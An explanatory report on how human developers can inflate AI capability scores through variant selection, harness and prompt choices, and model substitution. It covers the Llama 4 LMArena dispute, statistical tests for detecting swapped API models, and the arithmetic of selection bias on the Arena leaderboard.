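# How AI capability evaluations can be gamed by choosing the strongest models, setups and people

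## What a capability score measures and what a developer can choose

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as answer science questions or repair software. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, marks the answers and reports a score, usually the percentage of tasks solved. A benchmark is a set of tasks with fixed marking, so that many models can take the same test. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores. Companies quote the scores at product launches, customers use them to compare products, and regulators consult them when they assess what a system can do.

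A model's capability score depends on which version is tested, how long it may compute, what software runs it, which tasks count and sometimes which people take part. Each of these is a component, meaning anything that contributes to a score and that someone can choose. Gaming an evaluation means choosing components to get a score that supports a claim, when the thing the claim describes would not get that score if tested. A developer can do this without false figures, for example by publishing an accurate score for a setup that no customer will ever use and letting readers assume it is the product's score.

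### From the model to the published number

A developer has several choices to make even on a simple benchmark such as GPQA-Diamond, which consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions with four options each. The developer first chooses which model to test. By launch it may have several variants, which are versions of one model that differ in their training or tuning, and it may release only one of them. It then sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model computes before it answers. More effort generally raises both the score and the cost of running the test. The developer also decides how many attempts the model gets. Under pass@1 the model gets one attempt at each task, while under pass@k a task counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so extra attempts can raise the score but never lower it.

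A developer also has to choose how to word the question. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond. They differed in their instructions to the model and in temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Two of the programs came from OpenAI, and even those had different default temperatures, 0.5 and 1.0. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so that spread could be due to chance, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

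A developer has more to choose when the model has to carry out a job than when it answers multiple-choice questions. One choice is the harness, often called a scaffold, which is the software that feeds tasks to a model, manages its memory and tools, and collects its answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair problems, Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11%, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15%.

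A score also depends on the machine that runs the test. Terminal-Bench gives models tasks to complete through a computer's command line. In one example cited by Vals AI, a testing company, the model must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews, keep it under 150 megabytes and reach an accuracy of 0.62 on a private set of further reviews. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that if the machine strictly enforced its memory limit, a momentary spike in memory use could end a Terminal-Bench run that would otherwise have succeeded. The machines behind the public leaderboard tolerate such spikes. A model may therefore fail a task on a stricter machine because of the memory limit rather than a lack of skill.

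The private reviews in that task serve the same purpose as a benchmark's held-out test set, on a smaller scale. The evaluator withholds tasks so that developers cannot prepare a model for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that tests models on data withheld in this way, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme guards against contamination, in which test tasks or answers reach a model before or during the test.

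The evaluator then grades the answers. For GPQA-Diamond, a short program looks for the chosen letter, and for software repair, the evaluator runs the repaired code against a set of tests. A second model often grades free-text answers, and the choice of that model can shift the score noticeably.

Capability evaluations use people in two ways. A human baseline is the performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the model, so whoever picks the group determines the performance the model has to beat. Uplift studies measure how much giving people an AI system improves their performance, so the choice of participants directly affects the result.

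A capability score strictly applies only to the tasks tested, under the conditions used. Readers usually want an estimate of performance on all possible similar questions, which is more uncertain. NIST has proposed statistical models for estimating that uncertainty more precisely and tried them on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. The improved error bars still apply only to the setup that produced the data.

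### A better component, a lucky result or somebody else's result

Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on a benchmark and publishes the best score. The best-scoring prompt may really help, perhaps because it explains the answer format more clearly. A new test would then give about the same score, and the developer can honestly report the original score if the claim names the prompt.

The ten prompts may also be equally good, with one scoring higher because of lucky guesses. In that case, picking the 80% from Epoch AI's range of 74% to 80% would look like progress but mostly reflect luck. Testing N variants or setups and reporting only the highest score is called best-of-N selection. The part of that score due to luck, which disappears when the winner is tested again, is selection bias. Naming the prompt does not correct this bias, because the prompt was no better than the others.

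A score may also be real and repeatable but credited to the wrong model or setup. Much of it can come from the harness rather than the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this as the central issue in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses. Substitution is when a developer tests one model or variant and presents the score as that of another. Critics accused Meta of this in 2025, when a Llama 4 variant that the public could not download earned the leaderboard rank that Meta advertised.

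Of these cases, only choosing a component that really is better can support an honest claim, and only if the developer says in the claim what it selected. Outsiders who see only a high score can't tell which case produced it.

Evaluators need fresh tasks to tell skill from luck. The 2026 *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to divide a benchmark before they begin. They should use a handful of tasks for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The network considers tuning on the same tasks that produce the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

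Developers can also easily make this mistake in good faith. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. For each model and task, it compared the published score with the same model's scores across a range of prompts. Most published scores were above the median. Some of that excess may reflect a real fit between prompt and model, and a developer may simply have reported whatever worked best during development, which inflates the score as much as if they had intended to.

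### A catalogue of questionable practices

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) gives the fullest list of such choices, describing 44 practices that fall short of fraud but still undermine a reported result. It sorts them into contamination, cherrypicking and misreporting. Contamination gives the model an advantage on the particular test. Cherrypicking means choosing among runs, settings, tasks or comparisons to get a flattering result. Misreporting means describing results wrongly or leaving out information a reader would need to interpret them.

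Their distinction between "hacking" and "nerfing" is the most useful part for readers of comparison tables. A developer hacks a setting that all the models share, such as the prompt or the harness, by choosing the value that favours its own model. It nerfs a rival by giving that rival a weaker setup than it could have had. Both widen the gap in the table, but nerfing does so without raising the developer's own score.

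The boundaries between the families are unclear. A developer can train on examples chosen to closely resemble the test tasks, which has an effect close to memorisation even though no test task has leaked. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) says people assume this practice is behind high scores on SWE-bench.

Leech and colleagues claim that these practices exist but not that they know how common they are, and the length of their list is not evidence of frequency. The little measurement available is somewhat reassuring. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers, released between 2023 and 2025, and found no significant differences between the published GPQA-Diamond scores and the results of its own runs. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Because Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, the comparison could have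 detected large inflation but would have missed a small, consistent bias. A multiple-choice test like this one also gives developers far fewer choices than an agentic test, in which the model uses tools to work through a task.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly quoted and once from benchmarks they had not. If developers were tuning for the tests they quote, or quoting only the flattering ones, the first estimate should be higher. The differences between the two estimates were not much larger than those produced by splitting the benchmarks at random. This is evidence against gaming on a scale that would distort the whole field. It is weaker evidence about any single launch, because a benchmark counted as quoted even if only one developer had quoted it once.

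### Who certifies the result

At a product launch, the developer usually runs the tests, chooses which results to show and sells the product. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as "the best model for software engineering to date", which is both a capability claim and an advertisement. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that firms gain more from shaping the benchmarks themselves as more comes to depend on the scores, but it does not measure how often firms do this.

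Outside checks on these scores are limited. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, most often the limit on answer length or the temperature. Among 180 model-benchmark pairs with reports from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders' reports gave 16.6% of those settings on average, while the developers' reports gave none.

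98.2% of all the pairings had a score from only one party, so almost no score can be compared with a second one. That party is often an independent leaderboard rather than a developer. Common rules might make up for some of this, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance opened for comment in January 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

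Developers can fairly reply that a poor setup also mismeasures a model. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, tuning and repeated attempts, and gaming uses the same methods. The International Network agrees, noting that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a good one. The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, adds that realistic prompts and official harnesses are sometimes enough to show that papers introducing "hard" benchmarks underestimated the models.

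Academic testing gives some reason to think that a developer who tunes its own setup is correcting a real underestimate. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points below the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. But it is a problem if a developer tunes its own model carefully and runs rivals on default settings, because readers can't distinguish this from nerfing unless the developer publishes both setups.

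### What to ask of any score

The questions below are in order because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant. For example, a flawless harness doesn't help a buyer if the tested model is not for sale.

1. Which model and variant produced the score, at what reasoning effort, and is it the one on offer?
2. How many variants or setups did the developer try before it reported this one?
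3. How many attempts did the model get at each task, and how did they turn into one number?
4. Which harness ran the model, and did the rivals get an equally good one?
5. Which tasks counted, under what scoring rule and test conditions, and could the developer have prepared for them?
6. Which people took part, as a human baseline, as users or as unseen help?

Gringras and Salahshoor cite a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting, pass@1, averaged over 25 trials. This description covers more of the list than most do. It gives the model, the effort and the number of attempts, and the averaging means the score doesn't depend on a single lucky run. A reader would still need to know how many setups Anthropic had tried first and which harness it used.

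## Checking that the model tested is the model on offer

The best-known accusation of model substitution concerns Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta's announcement mentioned a special variant, but many readers thought the variant's score belonged to the model they could download.

### The Llama 4 launch

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models, Scout and the larger Maverick. Anyone could download their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The launch announcement, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That version ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena and now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site converts the votes into ratings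 like those used in chess.

People who tried Maverick elsewhere soon noticed that it behaved differently. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Llama 4*, wrote that the difference persisted even with Meta's recommended system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. He learned from Meta's own announcement that the leaderboard entry was a different model, which Meta had not released.

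LMArena responded on 8 April in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a version customised to please human voters. It also added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard and released more than 2,000 head-to-head results. The results showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

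A leaderboard screenshot in The Decoder showed that the downloadable version ranked 32nd by 12 April. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who had found it there a day earlier. The 30-place gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because neighbouring models often had very close scores. The experimental version's formatting doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because that version dropped only from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

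Meta's denials were narrower than some of the coverage suggested. In an anonymous post reproduced in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, someone claimed to have asked to resign over the team's practices. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* quotes the response of Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, to the claims then circulating. He denied that Meta had "trained on test sets" and blamed the uneven quality that users reported on services that had not yet finished setting the models up properly. A news report quoted in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* said he had denied a broader claim, that Meta had trained its models to do well on particular benchmarks while hiding their weaknesses.

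In his statement, Al-Dahle did not deny that Meta had entered a different variant. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experimented with all sorts of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The article also notes, in Meta's favour, that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had entered this one under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The name was accurate, but readers could not tell from it that the downloadable model might score much lower.

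### LeCun's account and the composite row

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the launch results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

This is a remarkable admission from someone so senior, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears because LeCun may have been repeating what colleagues told him. He had recently said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also didn't specify in the quoted remarks which models or benchmarks he meant. The remarks are equally consistent with a wide practice of choosing a variant for each test and with what was already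 public, the use of one variant for Chatbot Arena and another for everything else.

The wider practice would matter a great deal. Suppose a developer has three variants of a model and tests each on three benchmarks:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Variant A | 70 | 50 | 55 | 58.3 |
| Variant B | 55 | 68 | 52 | 58.3 |
| Variant C | 52 | 54 | 69 | 58.3 |
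| Best cell in each column | 70 | 68 | 69 | 69.0 |

The bottom row is a composite. Its average is 10.7 points higher than any variant's, but no existing model would get those scores. A rival model that scored 62 on all three benchmarks would have a higher average than A, B or C, yet it would score below the composite on every benchmark.

The scores in this example don't depend on luck, so an auditor who reran variant A on benchmark 1, B on benchmark 2 and C on benchmark 3 could reproduce the whole row. To detect the switch between variants, the auditor has to run one variant on all three benchmarks. A reader without access to the models can at least check whether every score is listed under the same full model identifier, and whether footnotes attribute some of the scores to a "chat", "experimental" or "high-compute" version.

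Composite rows are tempting because training a model for one purpose can make it worse at another. Meta wrote in its announcement that the biggest challenge in the last stage of training Maverick was balancing reasoning, conversation and the handling of different kinds of input. A composite row hides that trade-off, but a customer who downloads a single variant still faces it. A developer could fairly claim the higher scores by selling a system that combines the variants, but it would then have to test that system as a whole.

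Meta's announcement mixes results from two variants to a small extent. Its list of highlights puts the experimental version's leaderboard score of 1417 beside Maverick's results on other benchmarks. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, advises readers to keep the leaderboard claim separate from the benchmark tables in Meta's technical documentation.

### When one name covers several models

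Meta gave its two variants different names, but a company that offers a model through an API can change what produces the responses without changing the name. Many customers use models this way. Their software sends requests to a model on someone else's computers, and they see a name and the returned text.

A common reason for serving a different version of a model is to save money. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster, but its answers change slightly. A provider may also send requests to a less busy variant when demand is high. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that even well-meant changes like these can invalidate benchmark results obtained through the API. The score is then attributed to the wrong model, even though the evaluator did everything properly.

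Some products use several models. A router sends each request to one of them, usually to reserve the more expensive models for harder questions. Suppose a product's strong model would score 80% on a benchmark and its cheaper one 60%. If the router sent a random 30% of the tasks to the strong model and the rest to the cheaper one, the product would score 66% on average. A developer that published 80% as the product's score would be reporting the score of the strong model alone.

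Testing through the router avoids that error but can still overstate what customers get. Benchmark questions tend to look difficult, so the router may send nearly all of them to the strong model, and the product would then score close to 80%. A customer with simpler requests would mostly get answers from the cheap model. Evaluators should report the share of test requests that each model answered and, if the provider will disclose it, the share in ordinary use.

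Readers may also see scores labelled "with fallback", as in some 2026 entries from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. In ordinary engineering usage, a fallback is a second model that takes over when the first one refuses a request or fails to answer. The label doesn't show which model is the fallback or how often it answered. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and refuses 10, and its fallback then solves five of the refused tasks, the pair scores 65%. That score is fair for a product that includes the same fallback, but a customer who uses the first model alone should expect 60%.

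### Rerunning the test on the public version

An evaluator can start checking a published score by repeating the test through an ordinary customer account, using the developer's reported settings. LMArena did essentially this when it added the downloadable Maverick, and the result was clear within a week of the model's launch.

A lower score on the rerun doesn't prove that the model was swapped. During the same week, Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", and Scout's score on its combined index rose from 36 to 43, The Decoder reported, although the model hadn't changed. An evaluator should rule out differences in marking, prompts and settings before accusing anyone of swapping the model.

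A matching score doesn't prove that two models are the same either. Cai and colleagues ran five models and their quantised copies on four benchmarks and mostly found small differences. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% after quantisation. On GPQA-Diamond, the quantised copy scored higher, at 33.21% against 29.55%. Providers that don't disclose the temperature can also blame it for a small shortfall, because a higher temperature can lower a score too.

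A dishonest provider could also check incoming questions against a list of public benchmark questions, send any matches to the genuine model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues describe this as a possible attack but don't report catching anyone doing it. Evaluators can make this harder by mixing in new questions that resemble ordinary use.

Asking the model for its name is a poor check. In the same study, models usually identified their family and developer, but their answers about size or quantisation were correct less than 5% of the time. Telling non-Llama models in the system prompt that they were Llama also made their answers about identity much less reliable.

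### Comparing samples of answers

Statistical tests can detect changes to a model that barely affect its benchmark score, because they use the full text of the answers rather than just whether each one is correct. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, a standard way to check whether two sets of data come from the same source. The steps are as follows.

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts, typically 20 to 25, and collects about ten answers to each from a reference copy of the model.
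2. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API, with the same temperature and length limit, and collects as many answers again.
3. A program takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token, a word or piece of a word. It averages these counts for pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the API sample, and pairs with one answer from each.
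4. The program adds the two within-sample averages and subtracts twice the average for the mixed pairs. The result estimates the distance between the two sources.
5. The program shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

For example, suppose answers from the reference model match each other at 12 positions on average. If the API runs the same model in the same way, all three averages should be about 12, so the distance should be about 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If the API's answers match each other at 20 positions but match the reference model's answers at 10, the distance is 12 + 20 − 2 × 10 = 12. The shuffling then shows how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

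Such a test has a false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags an honest API, and a power, which is how often it catches a real difference. The auditor sets the false-alarm rate in advance, here at 5%. With ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. Watermarking adds a hidden statistical signal to the text. The test detected 16-bit precision, the mildest form of quantisation they tried, much less often.

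The test also detected fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a finished model. When Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. This suggests that a variant as distinctive as Meta's experimental Maverick would have been easy to tell from the released model, if anyone had been able to collect enough answers from both to the same prompts.

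Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial APIs that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. They had set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so they would have expected to flag fewer than one if all 31 had been honest. Each audit cost less than a dollar, even for the most expensive API. Only two of the nine companies involved had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Liang's role as a co-founder of Together AI, whose APIs passed every test, is a possible conflict of interest. The researchers disclosed this and said they had not shared the work with any of the companies before publication.

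A flag shows that the answers differ from those of the reference model, but not why. The provider might have quantised the model, set its temperature wrongly or replaced it. Some of the deviations were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B gave answers about as far from the reference as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. But a large distance doesn't always mean a worse score, since distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on a coding benchmark.

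### Where the tests fail

Providers can make a substitution harder to detect by swapping the model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues tested this with quantised copies of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy, the two-sample test caught the substitution about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, it rarely caught the substitution as often as 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantised copy. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median detection rate, but their median also covered watermarking and a more severe form of quantisation.

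The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the API. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the auditor draws about 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model and checks where the API's answer ranks among them. If the API runs the same model, its answers should rank high, middle and low equally often over many prompts.

Honest providers make both tests harder to use because they run the same model in different ways. They choose their own temperatures, penalise repeated words or add a system prompt, usually without saying so. An auditor who treats every difference as suspicious will accuse honest companies. In the main comparison in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), both tests had to tolerate these legitimate differences. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers coming from another model, neither test caught the substitution at all.

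Their own method, also called API-TAIL, looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. It measures how unlikely each answer is under a local copy of the model, then adjusts one temperature setting for the whole batch, which removes most of the effect of the provider's legitimate choices. Finally, it counts the answers that are still very unlikely and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's set-up would normally produce.

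The researchers checked the method on 26 honest APIs serving two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each API. They then replaced 10% of the answers with real answers from other models. With 200 requests, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

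The method was least effective when the substitute was an older release of the same model. On longer answers, it detected one provider's copy of the previous Qwen release at most 7% of the time, even when that copy supplied a quarter of the answers and the auditor made 400 requests. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, the method also flagged an API that openly adds its own system prompt, although adding a prompt is not secretly swapping the model. These results come from TokenRhythm Technologies, the company that developed the method, so an independent trial would be valuable.

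API-TAIL also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to audit closed models such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two-sample test doesn't need them, and Gao and colleagues note that an auditor can use earlier answers from the same API as the reference. Anyone who evaluates a closed model before release can therefore save several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts, then compare them with the public version's answers to check whether the model has changed.

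### Token probabilities and secure hardware

Some APIs return both the text and the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens at each step. These probabilities are much more sensitive to a change in the model's weights than the text is, so an auditor can run the same prompt on a trusted copy and compare them. According to Cai and colleagues, this is the strongest software check and can reveal quantisation or a minor version change.

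The same model produces slightly different probabilities on different chips and software, so an auditor has to decide in advance how large a difference to tolerate. Comparing answers word for word is even less reliable. When Cai and colleagues set two models to pick the most likely token every time, the APIs' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched those of local copies.

The check also depends on the provider's cooperation. Of 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, seven returned at least some probabilities, and the other four, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service, returned none. OpenAI returned the 20 most likely tokens, but outsiders have no trusted copy of its closed models for comparison.

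Secure hardware could give stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can produce a signed record of the software and weights running inside it. If an evaluator recorded the fingerprint of the tested weights, customers could check the product's weights against it. In a trial with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, the secure environment reduced the text produced per second by less than 3% but increased the delay before the first token by 16%. This approach requires the provider to adopt the system and users to trust the hardware maker.

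### What Arena now requires

After the Llama 4 dispute, LMArena said it would revise its policies. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from 30 April 2026. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, through downloadable weights, an API or a service such as ChatGPT. A developer can also get a score listed shortly before general release if it makes the model available in Arena's own chat and meets these conditions:

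- The developer confirms in writing that the pre-release model is identical to the one it intends to release.
- It announces publicly that the model will be available within two weeks of the score's publication.
- It gives Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

If the developer misses the deadline, withdraws access early or releases a different model, Arena removes the tested model until it can retest it. Under these rules, Meta could not have kept the experimental Maverick's rank while releasing only the standard version.

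The written confirmation makes clear who is responsible if the models differ, but it can't show that they are the same. The rules don't specify how Arena would detect a difference. Even a sincere promise could prove wrong if, for example, the team that runs the public service later quantised the model to save money. The promise also doesn't cover how many other variants the developer tried. Meta tested 27 variants privately before releasing Llama 4.

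The same weights can also behave differently depending on the setup. Arena lets developers choose a system prompt for their models, and a customer who uses the API without that prompt may get noticeably different answers. A confirmation would be more useful if it covered the system prompt, precision, temperature and any routing or fallback as well as the weights, and if the developer committed to announcing later changes.

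If Arena collected votes on a model before its release, it marks the score as preliminary until the public version has received enough new votes. If the public version is weaker, its score should fall as those votes arrive. This check works only if Arena's visitors get the same model as paying customers, and a provider that could recognise Arena's requests might treat them differently. Arena could reduce that risk by also sending some prompts through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the two sets of answers.

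## Counting the variants behind a best score

A developer can sell the same model it tested and still publish a score that is too high. If it tried 27 variants and released the one that scored best, some of that variant's lead was probably luck. The share due to luck depends on the number of variants, how much they really differed and how precisely the test measured each one. Arena's leaderboard is a good case for estimating it, because outsiders have counted some of the private variants and the number of votes largely determines the error in a score.

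### From votes to a score

Arena can't rank models simply by how often they win, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would come out too high. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and online games. The method gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of model i beating model j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

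P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(β_j − β_i))

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes and converts them to points:

Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

On this scale, a model with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead only about 51.4%.

The votes are a sample, and a different few thousand visitors would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, derive it from the amount of statistical information in one vote between evenly matched models, which is 0.25. After n votes the standard error of β is 1/√(0.25n), or 2/√n, and in Arena points it is:

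standard error ≈ 347 / √n

A model's score therefore has a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. Halving the error takes four times as many votes. Votes on uneven matches provide less information, so the real errors are usually somewhat larger.

### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model, and each score has a standard error of 6.3 points. Each copy is as likely to score too low as too high, but the higher of the two scores is on average 3.6 points above the model's true score. A developer that publishes only the higher score gains those points without improving the model.

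The same thing happens with any larger number of entries. Let F(x) be the probability that a single entry scores x or less. The best of N independent entries scores x or less only if all of them do, which has probability F(x)^N. For example, if each entry has a 90% chance of scoring 1210 or less, all ten out of ten do so only 35% of the time. The best entry is more likely than a single entry to exceed any score that a single entry might or might not exceed, so its average is higher. Singh and colleagues prove this whenever the scores vary.

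If the variants' scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the highest of N scores lies on average e_N standard deviations above the mean, where e_N is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Because e_N grows more slowly as N rises, going from one variant to ten raises the expected best score far more than going from 27 to 50.

Variants usually differ in quality as well as luck. Let s_T be the standard deviation of their true scores and s_N the standard error of each measurement, which acts as noise. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s_T² + s_N²), and picking the highest gives:

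expected gain = e_N × √(s_T² + s_N²)

The gain is the winner's measured score minus the average true score of the variants. Noise makes up s_N² / (s_T² + s_N²) of the variance in measured scores and, on average, the same share of the gain. That share of the gain is selection bias, and the rest is a real difference in quality.

For example, 27 variants might have true scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, each measured with about 3,000 votes, so that s_N is 6.3. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(225 + 40), or about 16.3. Multiplying by 2.0 gives an expected gain of about 33 points. Noise accounts for 40/265 of the variance, or 15%, so about 5 of the 33 points come from noise and the other 28 are real.

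The 15-point spread is an assumption for this example. The next table compares it with the case where all variants are identical, again with about 3,000 votes each.

| Variants tested | Gain if identical (all luck) | Gain if true spread is 15 | Real part | Luck |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| 27 | 13 | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| 50 | 14 | 37 | 31 | 6 |

Variants that differ more in quality produce a larger gain but less luck, because the winner then depends mostly on quality. Luck is greatest when the variants are identical, so its average is at most e_N × s_N. Calculating this limit requires the number of variants and the number of votes, but not how good the variants were.

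Singh and colleagues approximate e_N as √(2 ln N), which is too high for numbers like these. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the approximation gives a gain of 17.7 points, while the exact value gives about 14.

### How outsiders counted Meta's variants

Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues looked for them on the site itself. Between January and March 2025, they ran a program that took part in 5,864 comparisons, about 150 a day. It asked the two unnamed models who they were and recorded the answers. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this should not have changed the rankings. As a further precaution, the program asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie.

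This crawl was one part of a larger audit. The other data covered about two million comparisons and 243 public models from 42 providers, but only the crawl could reveal private variants.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. About 500 more comparisons on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks revealed another 16 from Meta, bringing its total to 43. The abstract of the paper's later conference version refers only to "one provider" that tested 27 variants before one of its models appeared publicly in second place.

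These counts are estimates, because they rely on the models' own answers about who made them. The amount of evidence also varies. The attribution of a variant called "kronus" to Meta rests on 73 answers, while two of the 27 attributions rest on a single answer each. The crawl also found 14 private models whose developers the researchers could not identify.

The crawl probably missed some variants too. It found six private models from Cohere, the company where eight of the paper's 13 authors worked. Arena counted nine from the start of 2025, although its count continued after the crawl ended. If the crawl missed some of Cohere's models, it may have missed some of Meta's.

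On the other hand, some of the 27 may have been candidates for Scout rather than Maverick. If only half were candidates for Maverick, the expected gain in the example falls from 33 points to about 27 points. The exact count has a limited effect because e_N grows slowly with N.

Cohere has a conflict of interest, which the paper discloses. The company enters its own models on Arena, and the research began after its staff noticed that Arena was showing one of them to visitors less often than rival models.

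### The live tests

The crawl showed how many variants Meta had but not how they scored. Singh and colleagues entered Cohere's models on Arena to see how much choosing the best variant could raise a score in practice.

In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena later listed the scores as 1054, with a margin of 18 to 22 points, and 1069, plus or minus 27. These intervals overlap heavily. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard errors were about 10 and 14 points, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a third of the time.

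Arena objected that such a gap was ordinary statistical noise and no evidence of different performance. That is true, and Singh and colleagues would agree, since they knew the copies were identical. They argued that a developer could keep the higher score and discard the lower one. Arena has a stronger argument about the ranks, because it takes the intervals into account when it ranks models. The four models that scored between the copies therefore do not show that one copy would have ranked four places higher.

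The researchers also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were finalists in Cohere's internal testing, and each did slightly better on a different group of benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. Neither the paper's discussion nor Arena's reply gives intervals for this pair. If the errors were similar to those for the smaller model, identical copies would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so at least part of the gap was probably real. But a single pair gives a very poor estimate of how much variants usually differ.

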